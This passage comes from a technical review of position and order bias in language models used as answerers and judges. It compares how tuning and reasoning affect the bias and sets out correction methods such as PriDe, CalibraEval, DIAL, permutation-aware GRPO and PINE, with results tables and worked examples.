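| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 14.3 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
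| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 12.8 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 24.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 25.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 6.7 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 15.9 | 6.5 |

The bias rose in four of the five pairs on MMLU and three on ARC, but fell in all five on CommonsenseQA. ARC and CommonsenseQA have only about 1,200 questions each, so even an unbiased model would have an RStd of 2 or 3 on them.

Changes in accuracy explain part of this pattern. Tuning raised accuracy by more than 3 points in six of the 15 comparisons, and RStd fell in all six. Llama 2 7B, for example, went from 31.9% to 56.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so it had far fewer questions left to guess on. RStd rose in seven of the other nine comparisons. But changes in accuracy can't explain why Falcon 40B's RStd on MMLU nearly doubled.

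RStd also depends on how developers tune a model. Vicuna 1.5 starts from the same Llama 2 base models as Meta's chat versions, but its developers tuned it on conversations shared by users. At 13 billion parameters, RStd on MMLU was 7.5 for the base model, 14.3 for Meta's chat version and 8.2 for Vicuna. Vicuna had a lower RStd than Meta's chat version on all three tests, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

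Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, found a clearer benefit from tuning. The models read statements such as "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla" and had to say which has a flat tail. In some prompts, the correct answer to every demonstration was the animal named first, and in others the one named last. A model that had only learned to copy the position would fail when the test question broke the pattern.

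Several base models failed in this way, including OLMo-7B. The tuned versions of OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B all stayed above chance on average. However, OLMo-7B-Instruct still favoured the animal named first, even when the last one was correct in every demonstration. The base model's published results combine both kinds of demonstrations, so it is unclear whether tuning created this preference or the base model already had it.

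Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, confirm that newer chat models can still be sensitive to order. For 200 computer science questions, they put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Accuracy depended on the position, especially for Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They tested the base models differently, by changing the correct answers' position in the demonstrations, so the results don't show whether tuning raised or lowered the bias.

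Further training can target position directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B, already an instruction-tuned model, to choose between investments with almost no regard for risk. The researchers also showed the model two identical investments and scored how evenly it divided its probability between A and B:

1 − |P(A) − P(B)|/(P(A) + P(B))

An even split between A and B scores 1. The original model averaged 0.84, and a first round of training that targeted only its attitude to risk lowered this to 0.61. A second version, which also penalised favouring A or B when the options were identical, reached 0.99. That version also used more training data and ran for longer, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

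### Human-like biases that are not order effects

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, report that tuning strengthens biases known from human psychology. They tested three:

- The decoy effect is a shift towards one of two products after the addition of a third that is clearly worse than it.
- The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one with a higher expected value.
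- Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows.

Instruction tuning raised bias scores in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five scores in each of three model families. Each score is the share of target answers when the prompt contains the biasing feature minus the share when it doesn't. For the certainty effect, the score rose from 0.00 in the original GPT-3 to 0.67 in text-davinci-003, and from 0.03 in Mistral 7B to 0.29 in its tuned version. However, the researchers used different methods for the two kinds of model, comparing the probabilities of set answers for the base models and usually reading the generated text for the tuned ones.

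These are not order effects, because the prompts differ in content. Depending on the test, one version adds a product, makes a gain certain or replaces invented words with real ones. Itzhak and colleagues also presented the options in every order in the decoy and certainty tests, so a preference for the first position would favour each option equally often.

Order may still affect the size of the decoy scores. A model that always picked the first option would choose the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. The original GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the two decoy tests. It may have been choosing by position or at random, in which case part of the later increase came from basing choices more on the products.

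### How reasoning could change the effect of order

A model that answers directly has to choose a letter as soon as it has read the prompt. If it reasons first, it can work out a solution or find a mistake in one of the answers, then choose the letter that matches. A preference for the letter A should then matter less, since the reasoning has largely determined the answer before the model writes the letter.

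A model that reasons before answering still reads the items in a particular order. If it favours the first answer, it may start by listing that answer's strengths and then judge the second by the same points. The bias would then enter through the reasoning and carry over to the final verdict.

Reasoning can also reduce flips without weakening the preference for a position. If the model finds an error in one answer, the judged difference in quality between the two grows, so swapping their order is less likely to change the winner.

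### Reasoning on tasks with a correct answer

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. The table gives results in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, where each pair has a better and a worse answer. RewardBench's reasoning category covers mathematics and programming.

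| Category | Consistency, direct | Consistency, thinking | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 72.8 | 80.0 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 88.9 | 93.4 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 96.4 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Thinking cut the average flip rate roughly in half, from 16.6% to 8.7%. Both modes used random decoding, so random variation between runs probably accounts for some of the flips in each.

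The figures also allow a check on whether thinking weakened the position preference itself, though only a rough one because the consistency figures come from a sample of 1,000 pairs. Each flipped pair produces one right verdict and one wrong one. In the reasoning category, flipped pairs therefore account for 11.8 of the 22.9 points of error without thinking and 1.8 of the 3.9 points with it, or about half in both cases. In hard chat, their share of the errors rose from about a third to almost half. Thinking made the judge right more often, but it did not reduce errors due to order by a larger proportion than other errors.

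In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The table compares their accuracy with the five options in the original order and after one random shuffle.

| Model | Original | Shuffled | Right in only one order | Same answer in five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
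| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% | 44.6% |

Ku concludes that none of the models has a position bias. The stable accuracy is weak support for this, because a random shuffle moves correct answers into favoured positions about as often as it moves them out. A model that picked A whenever it was unsure would also score about the same both times. The better evidence is that no model chose any letter significantly more or less often than an even spread. This matters most for the two small models, which were wrong often enough that a strong preference would have shown.

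Those two models were right in only one of the two orders on 25% to 30% of questions, but much of this is probably noise. If five reruns don't all agree, at least 4 of the 10 pairs of runs differ. Two runs of the 7B model therefore disagreed at least 26% of the time even with the options in the same order.

All the shuffled tests had thinking switched on, so the study does not show that reasoning removed a bias. In a separate test, Ku switched thinking off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and their accuracy fell to about 95%. Repeating the shuffle with thinking off would have provided the missing comparison, although models this accurate make few errors in which a bias could appear.

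Prompting a model to reason has had mixed results. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step, its RStd fell from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU but rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC. Accuracy changed by less than half a point on both. Li and colleagues used a similar prompt on eight newer models and found a smaller answer-moving gap in six of them.

The GPT-3.5 result fits poorly with the idea that the bias is mainly a preference for certain letters. If that preference acted only when the model wrote its final letter, reasoning first should have removed most of the bias. Either the reasoning did not determine the answer, or the letters and positions had already influenced the reasoning.

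### Reasoning about investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that step-by-step reasoning can strengthen a position preference. Its models chose between two investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The researchers modelled the difference between the model's scores for A and B as

score(A) − score(B) = α + κ(Δμ − βΔR)

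Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, and ΔR is the difference in risk, measured as the squared return plus the squared standard deviation. The parameter β measures the model's aversion to risk, and κ measures how strongly it responds to the investments' merits. The order term α is positive if the model leans towards the first option. Option A always came first, but the researchers report similar results with other labels.

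The table lists α and κ with and without step-by-step reasoning. The ratio α/κ is the lean in percentage points of expected return, with R held fixed.

| Model | α, direct | α, reasoning | κ, direct | κ, reasoning | α/κ, direct | α/κ, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
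| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

When two investments are equally attractive, an α of 0.172 means a 54% chance of choosing the first, and an α of 2.628 means a 93% chance. Some of the increase in α is a change of scale, because reasoning makes the final letter more certain, which enlarges every difference between the scores and so raises κ too. But α rose faster than κ in the first three models. For Llama, being listed first had the same effect as 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14.4 with it, in an experiment where expected returns ranged only from 2% to 18%.

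The reversal in Qwen3 8B is less convincing. Without reasoning, its α was 0.305 on the main set of investment pairs but about −1 on random sets of pairs. The direction of its bias already depended on which investments it compared, so its negative α with reasoning may not reflect a general change.

The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise a position preference or make the choice depend on where the reasoning happens to start, but they did not test either explanation. One could take the reasoning from one order, correct its references to A and B, and insert it into the prompt with the options swapped. If the model then chose the same investment in both orders, the order effect must have arisen while it was writing the reasoning.

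### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement. In mathematics, reasoning can uncover a fact that makes one answer clearly better. But no calculation can show how much risk a person should accept for a higher return, so the model's answer depends on which considerations it stresses, and the order of the options may influence that.

The investment study supports this even without reasoning. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons across seven models. It determined 14% of choices that required a trade-off between risk and return, and 42% of choices between investments the model valued about equally.

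But reasoning can help even on matters of preference. On Won and colleagues' dilemmas, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured the same letter in both orders far less often when it reasoned. On Lin and colleagues' lists of 160 candidates, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but barely reduced the preference for early positions, even though the answers could be checked.

Size alone can't explain the disagreement, since the judge that became more consistent had 4 billion parameters and the models with a stronger position bias had 8 or 9 billion. A model may still need some minimum ability before reasoning helps. With thinking switched on, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 47% on hard chat and 48% on safety. Always picking the first answer would have scored 50%, because each pair appeared in both orders.

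Another possible explanation is that the Qwen3 judge and DeepSeek V4 Flash were trained to reason, while the models in the investment study were only prompted to. Training may teach a model to check an early conclusion before committing to it. However, prompted reasoning helped in most of Li and colleagues' tests, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B was less stable than the ordinary one when Wang and colleagues reversed the rating scale.

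The existing studies differ in task, model and kind of reasoning all at once. Qwen3 8B would be well suited to separating these factors because it has a built-in thinking mode and already appears in the investment study. An experimenter could test it on the same investments and on a set of mathematics answers, using direct answers, prompted reasoning and the thinking mode, with both orders and identical reruns for each. If the thinking mode reduced flips only in mathematics, the type of task would be the better explanation. If it also reduced flips for investments while prompted reasoning did not, the better explanation would be the training behind the thinking mode.

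## Removing the influence of order

Larger models, instruction tuning and reasoning reduce order effects on some tasks but not others, so evaluators also need corrections that work with any model. These corrections can have three aims. The most modest is to cancel order effects on average, so that no system gains over a whole evaluation from the position of its answers. A stricter aim is to make each verdict independent of order, a property called permutation invariance. The third is to make the verdicts correct.

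Achieving the first two aims does not achieve the third. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders and may be wrong every time. In a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and other formatting. Four judges chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one, by 40 to 76 percentage points. Running each pair in both orders changed these margins by at most 6 points.

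### Random order and swapping

The correction that requires the fewest judgements is to judge each pair once and choose the order by coin toss. Neither system then has a positional advantage on average, but the coin toss determines the verdict on every order-sensitive pair. If 30 out of 100 pairs are order-sensitive, this adds a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points to a system's win rate.

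Judging every pair in both orders takes two calls per pair and removes the noise due to order. But if the aim is only to compare two systems, the second call may be more useful on a new pair. Suppose the systems are evenly matched, the verdict flips with the order on 30% of pairs, and a flipped pair counts as half a win for each side. Then 100 pairs in both orders give a standard error of 4.2 points, and 200 different pairs in random order give 3.5. With the same number of calls, using both orders is more precise only if more than half of the pairs flip. Using both orders also measures the flip rate, which can't be done with one random order per pair.

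Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test breaks the link between position and correctness, so a model that guesses by position gets a quarter of its guesses right on four-option questions, whatever position it prefers. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, argue that shuffling is not enough, because Claude 3 Haiku still favoured some positions afterwards. Their method uses prompts without content to find a model's favourite positions, then puts the correct answer more often in the others. This can overcorrect. Suppose a model guesses the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the correct answer's chance of landing in each is inversely proportional to those rates. Only 19% of its guesses would be right, so it would score lower than an unbiased model with the same knowledge. The method also requires knowing the correct answer, which rules it out for most judging.

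Evaluators who run the judge on both orders often count a win only if the two verdicts agree, and otherwise call a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The rule makes the final verdict independent of order, apart from random variation between repeated runs, but it can leave many pairs without a winner. On the equal-length summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, it would do so for 24% to 53% of pairs.

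Soumik tested the rule on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal. The table shows percent agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
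| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Differences in scoring explain much of the contrast. Human raters judged some MT-Bench pairs to be ties, so an extra tie from swapping can be correct. On LLMBar every tie counts as an error, so a judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders. Contradictory verdicts on about 22% of pairs would produce GPT-4o's 11-point loss. If a tie earned half a point, the expected score would be the same as with one random order. Soumik advises against swapping on such benchmarks, which is sensible if every pair needs a winner. Swapping does not cause this loss when the measure is a win rate that counts ties as half.

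A better prompt produces fewer contradictions. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to reason and fill in a rubric before giving its verdict, ties after swapping fell from 32.8% to 12.5% on MT-Bench, and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. In the study of equal-length summaries, having judges analyze each summary separately and then allowing "equal" verdicts also reduced contradictions. Telling judges to ignore order has not worked reliably.

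Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in all five judges, but measured it on pairs of identical answers with ties allowed. A judge can call two identical texts a tie and still change its verdict on different texts when their order is swapped, as the LLMBar results suggest these judges do.

PORTIA, the system in *Split and Merge*, was an early alternative to calling a tie. It cuts both answers into segments and interleaves them, so that the judge reads matching parts side by side. If the two orders still disagree, PORTIA searches for cuts that make the segments more alike and runs the comparison again. When judges were asked to name the better answer, Claude 2's consistency rose from 28% to 83% and GPT-4's from 93% to 97%. Some of the increase comes from the second attempt, since a judge that chose at random would be consistent 50% of the time after one attempt and 75% after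 two. *Split and Merge* states that PORTIA addresses only contradictions between orders, not a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad.

### Averaging over permutations

An evaluator who has the model's probabilities can have it answer a question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability across them, instead of declaring ties. For n options, using every order takes n! calls, which is 2 for a pair, 24 for four options and 120 for five. Using only cyclic permutations takes n calls. For the options W, X, Y and Z, these are the orders WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY. Each option appears once in every position and once beside every answer letter, so a constant bonus for a position or letter raises all four averages equally.

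Averaging over all 24 orders makes the result independent of the original order, because the average always uses the same 24 prompts. A cyclic average can still depend on the original order, because the 24 orders form six separate cyclic sets and the original order determines which set the evaluator uses. In the set above, X also directly follows W in three of the four orders, so an effect of neighbouring options may remain. The choice of set seems to matter little in practice, since Zheng, Zhou and colleagues got similar results with other sets of n orders that balance letters and options.

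They also found that cyclic averaging makes the probabilities more even and sometimes changes a confident answer, occasionally to the option that had ranked last. GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities were not available, so they estimated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt, which greatly increases the amount of text to generate.

Removing the bias does not guarantee better agreement with people. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, averaging over rubric orders improved agreement mainly for strongly biased judges.

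### PriDe: dividing out a preference for a label

PriDe, the method that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues propose, runs several orders on a small sample of questions and uses the result to correct the rest. It assumes that the probability of a label is the product of two things: a prior, meaning the model's general preference for that label, and a content term for the option beside it. For label dᵢ in order I,

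P(dᵢ | I) = prior(dᵢ) × content(option beside dᵢ in I) / Z(I)

where Z(I) makes the probabilities in that order add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(dᵢ | I) = log prior(dᵢ) + log content(option beside dᵢ in I) − log Z(I)

Now average this over a cyclic permutation. Every label stands beside every option once, so the average content term is the same for all labels. The average of log Z(I) is also the same for all labels, because Z depends only on the order. The labels can therefore differ only in their priors, which gives

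prior(dᵢ) ∝ exp(average of log P(dᵢ | I) over the n orders)

The prior reflects the combined effect of an option's letter and its position. Dividing each observed probability by the prior, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, leaves the content terms.

Suppose a judge compares answers x and y in both orders. It gives position A a probability of 0.7 when x is there and 0.6 when y is there, so it chooses A both times. Averaging the logarithms of each position's probabilities is the same as taking their geometric mean, which is 0.648 for A (from 0.7 and 0.6) and 0.346 for B (from 0.3 and 0.4). Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives priors of 0.652 for A and 0.348 for B.

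| Order | Observed, x | Observed, y | Divided by prior, x | Divided by prior, y | Corrected, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x at A, y at B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.555 |
| y at A, x at B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.555 |

After the correction, the judge chooses x in both orders.

With two options, PriDe is the paired-comparison model with an order term. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

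logit P(A) = log[content(x)/content(y)] + log[prior(A)/prior(B)]

when x is at A. The first part is the difference in strength, and the second is the order term g. In the example the two logits are 0.847 and 0.405. Half their sum is 0.626, which is g, and half their difference is 0.221, which corresponds to the corrected probability of 0.555.

Averaging the probabilities directly would give x a probability of 0.55, which is almost the same. The methods differ much more when the bias is strong. In the earlier example of a judge with a g of −4.7 and an underlying preference of 95%, averaging over both orders gave 57%, while removing the order term would recover the 95%.

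PriDe needs few extra calls because it uses one prior for many questions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues run all n cyclic orders on about 5% of the questions, average the priors, and use the result to correct the answer to each remaining question after a single call. For four-option questions, this takes an average of 1.15 calls per question. PriDe works without knowing the correct answers, and priors estimated from 2% of the questions were similar to those estimated from 20%. Most of the answers it changes are low-confidence ones, and the new answer is usually the model's original second choice.

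### Where the assumption of independence fails

PriDe assumes that a model's assessment of a text does not depend on its position, and that the model's preference for a label does not depend on the texts. If the evaluator estimates a separate prior for each pair, the data cannot disprove these assumptions, because with two observed probabilities and two unknowns, some prior always fits.

PriDe's shared prior cancels only the judge's average preference, so it can fail when the preference varies from pair to pair. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.8 in both orders of one pair and 0.2 in both orders of another. The average is 0.5, which amounts to no preference, so dividing by it changes nothing and both verdicts still flip when the order is swapped.

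The preference can also change with the prompt. DeepSeek V3.1's preference reversed when the article's position in the prompt changed, so a prior estimated with one layout would worsen the bias in the other. PriDe also failed on reversed rating scales, where the flips probably depended on the text. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues applied a prior from one subject area to another, bias still fell, but accuracy dropped slightly if the areas were very different. They recommend estimating a new prior when the material changes.

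The correction has almost no effect when the judge reasons before its verdict, because the reasoning pushes the final probabilities close to 0 or 1. With the priors above, an observed probability of 0.998 for A becomes 0.996, even if order influenced the reasoning.

### CalibraEval: learning the shape of the correction

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, consider PriDe's multiplication too simple and let the data determine the correction. They look for a function f that turns the observed probability of A into a corrected one. For each pair in an estimation set, the judge sees three layouts:

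- s₀ is the probability of A when x is labelled A and comes first.
- s₁ is the probability of A when x is still labelled A but comes second.
- s₂ is the probability of A when y is labelled A and comes first.

If order and labels had no influence, f(s₀) would equal f(s₁), and f(s₀) and f(s₂) would add up to 1. The method chooses f to minimise the total, over all pairs, of

(f(s₀) + f(s₂) − 1)² + (f(s₀) − f(s₁))² − λ(f(s₀) − f(s₂))²

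The first two terms penalise inconsistency. With those terms alone, f = 0.5 for every input would be a perfect solution, which would remove order sensitivity but leave the judge unable to favour any answer. The third term prevents this by rewarding a difference between the two corrected probabilities. Because the method never uses the right answers, this term rewards decisive judgements whether or not they are correct.

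The function f must also never decrease, so a higher observed probability of A never gives a lower corrected one. In the worked example, f could map 0.7 to a value above one half and 0.6 to a value below it, as PriDe does. But if a pair produces the same probability in both orders, f returns the same value for both, and the corrected probabilities don't show which answer the judge prefers.

On RewardBench, the spread of GPT-3.5 Turbo's recalls fell from 16.8 points to 8.5 with PriDe and to 5.5 with CalibraEval. Accuracy changed much less, rising from 65.3% to 66.4% with PriDe and to 67.1% with CalibraEval. GPT-4o was already consistent and gained almost nothing from either method.

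These tests used every test pair for estimation, which took three calls per pair. An evaluator could average both orders with two calls, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison. CalibraEval makes more sense with a small estimation set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 10% of the pairs achieved over 85% of the improvement from using all of them, at an average of 1.2 calls per pair.

### DIAL: separating order from agreement with people

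Cai and colleagues treat order effects and disagreement with people as separate problems. DIAL first gives each judge its own score for every item and its own order term. Setting the order term to zero gives the judge's preferences without the order effect.

Averaging the two orders before fitting the scores would distort them. Suppose a judge has an order term of 2, X is stronger than Y by 1, and Y is stronger than Z by 1. Averaged over both orders, X beats Y 61.1% of the time, and Y beats Z equally often. A paired-comparison model fitted to those two results predicts that X beats Z 71.1% of the time, but the true average is 74.1%. The ranking of the three items is preserved, but no single set of scores fits all three averages.

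The second stage uses a limited number of human comparisons. DIAL looks for what the judges' scores have in common and, optionally, the main ways in which they differ. It then uses the human comparisons to decide how much weight each of these patterns deserves. For large samples, Cai and colleagues derive the expected error in predicting human choices. With N items, n human comparisons and d patterns, it is approximately

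human comparisons alone: (N − 1)/(2n)

human comparisons with the judges' patterns: d/(2n) + Δ

Here Δ is the error that remains because people's preferences do not fit the judges' patterns. With 20 items, 200 human comparisons and one pattern, the first error is 0.0475 and the second is 0.0025 + Δ, so the judges help if Δ is below 0.045. More human comparisons reduce every part of these errors except Δ, so with enough human data the judges would make the estimate worse. DIAL adjusts the weight on the judges' verdicts to allow for this.

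Cai and colleagues tested the method on over 410,000 verdicts by 21 judges, covering three benchmarks with human preferences. They report that it made better use of scarce human labels and still worked when some items appeared first more often than others. The first stage alone would give each judge's opinion without the order effect, even if that opinion differed greatly from people's.

### Training a model to be consistent

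Training can reduce order sensitivity in the model itself, so that each verdict needs only one call. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapt GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary GRPO, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

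Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and writes eight responses for each order of the same two answers. All eight are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO compares each response only with others in the same order, so they all score the same as their average and the judge learns nothing. The permutation-aware version compares all 16 responses with a single average, so the judge becomes more likely to pick the first answer when it is better and less likely to pick it when it is worse.

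Each response receives +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. It receives another +1 if it picks the same text as its counterpart in the other order, and another −1 if it does not. Multiple-choice questions are shown in five orders, four cyclic and one reversed. For these, the consistency reward goes to responses that match the most common choice across all 40 responses. Smaller rewards depend on length and format.

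The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs in which one response is objectively more correct.

| Version | MT-Bench, same choice in both orders | MT-Bench, right in both | JudgeBench, same choice in both orders | JudgeBench, right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 82.5 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 34.8 |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 86.4 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 45.3 |

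On MT-Bench, most of the gain in consistency came from ordinary GRPO, which also trained on both orders but treated them as unrelated examples. The permutation-aware version helped more on JudgeBench, where it raised consistency by a further 7 points.

After this training, Qwen3-8B was consistent on 70.0% of JudgeBench pairs but right in both orders on only 45.3%, so it chose the worse response both times on about a quarter of the pairs. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have the same problem, with 58.3% consistent and 32.4% right in both orders, but these figures conflict with the paper's reported accuracy of 57.1%, because they allow at most 53.3%.

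Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested PriDe and CalibraEval, which raised Qwen3-8B's consistency on MT-Bench to only 66.7% and 62.1%, respectively. These figures have a similar arithmetic problem, so the comparison is rough.

The training did not completely remove the influence of order. On PreferenceBench, another set of pairs, the trained Llama model chose the same text 87.2% of the time after an ordinary swap, in which the texts move and the letters stay. It did so 66.9% of the time when each text kept its letter as it moved, and 62.8% of the time when only the letters changed places. The last two layouts are unusual because they list B before A, but a model that had learned to ignore layout would still have chosen the same text.

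Training also requires examples with known answers and access to the model's weights. The researchers selected examples on which Llama 3.1 8B had given contradictory answers. Each time an example came up in training, it required 16 responses if it was a pair or 40 if it was a multiple-choice question.

### PINE: making the input order invisible

The parallel layout for Laya prevented the options from attending to one another, which nearly eliminated order effects. PINE, introduced in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), instead lets all candidates attend to one another in both directions. The causal mask still applies within each candidate, so the order of its words still matters.

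PINE also replaces the position numbers. When the tokens of one candidate attend to the others, PINE treats that candidate as the last in the list. It orders the other candidates by how strongly those tokens would attend to them without position information, with the strongest closest. For tokens after the list, where the model forms its answer, PINE orders the candidates in the same way.

None of these steps uses the candidates' original order. The initial word representations do not depend on that order, and if the hidden states entering a layer do not depend on it, neither do the states leaving it. By induction over the layers, the output is invariant to permutations of the candidates, without any training.

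The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. The average column is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
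| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare PINE's accuracy with that of a random shuffle and find a gain of 8.1 points for Llama 3 8B and 8.7 for the 70B version. But a random shuffle should score close to the average of the two orders, and for both Llama models it scored below either one. Compared with the average, PINE gains 0.2 points for the 8B model and 3.5 for the 70B. It still helps four of the six models by at least 3 points, but it lowers Qwen1.5 72B's accuracy by about 7.

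Two judges can be equally free of order effects and still differ in accuracy. On the full benchmark, Llama 3 8B with PINE is right 66.7% of the time. Order can't affect its verdicts, so the remaining third are wrong whichever answer comes first. An older method, which hides the candidates from one another and gives them the same position numbers, also removes order effects but scored 61.7%.

PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing for a pair, and about eight times as long for a question with 20 documents. With PINE, Llama 3 70B gained 1.2 points on these questions when there were 10 documents and lost 2.0 when there were 20. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM provides the same kind of guarantee by replacing the usual position encoding and causal mask with versions designed for sets.

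### Costs and requirements

PINE and consistency training require access to the model's weights, so evaluators who use a commercial judge have to choose among the other methods. In the table, n is the number of options. Staged selection or a few random shuffles is more practical when a list is too long for n calls.

| Method | Cost | Requirements | Is each verdict independent of order? |
|---|---|---|---|
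| Random order | 1 call | None | No |
| Both orders, contradictions as ties | 2 calls | None | Yes, apart from repeat noise |
| Cyclic averaging | n calls | Probabilities or repeated samples | For pairs; otherwise only for rotations of the list |
| Full averaging | n! calls | Probabilities or repeated samples | Yes, apart from repeat noise |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1 + 0.05(n − 1) calls | Probabilities or repeated samples | No |
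| CalibraEval with a 10% sample | 1.2 calls per pair | Probabilities | No |
| DIAL | Many linked comparisons, not all in both orders | Some human comparisons for the second stage | Its fitted scores are, if the order term is constant |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | Training, then 1 call | Weights and examples with known answers | No, but flips are rarer |
| PINE | About 2 times the usual time for pairs, 8 times for 20 documents | Weights | Yes |
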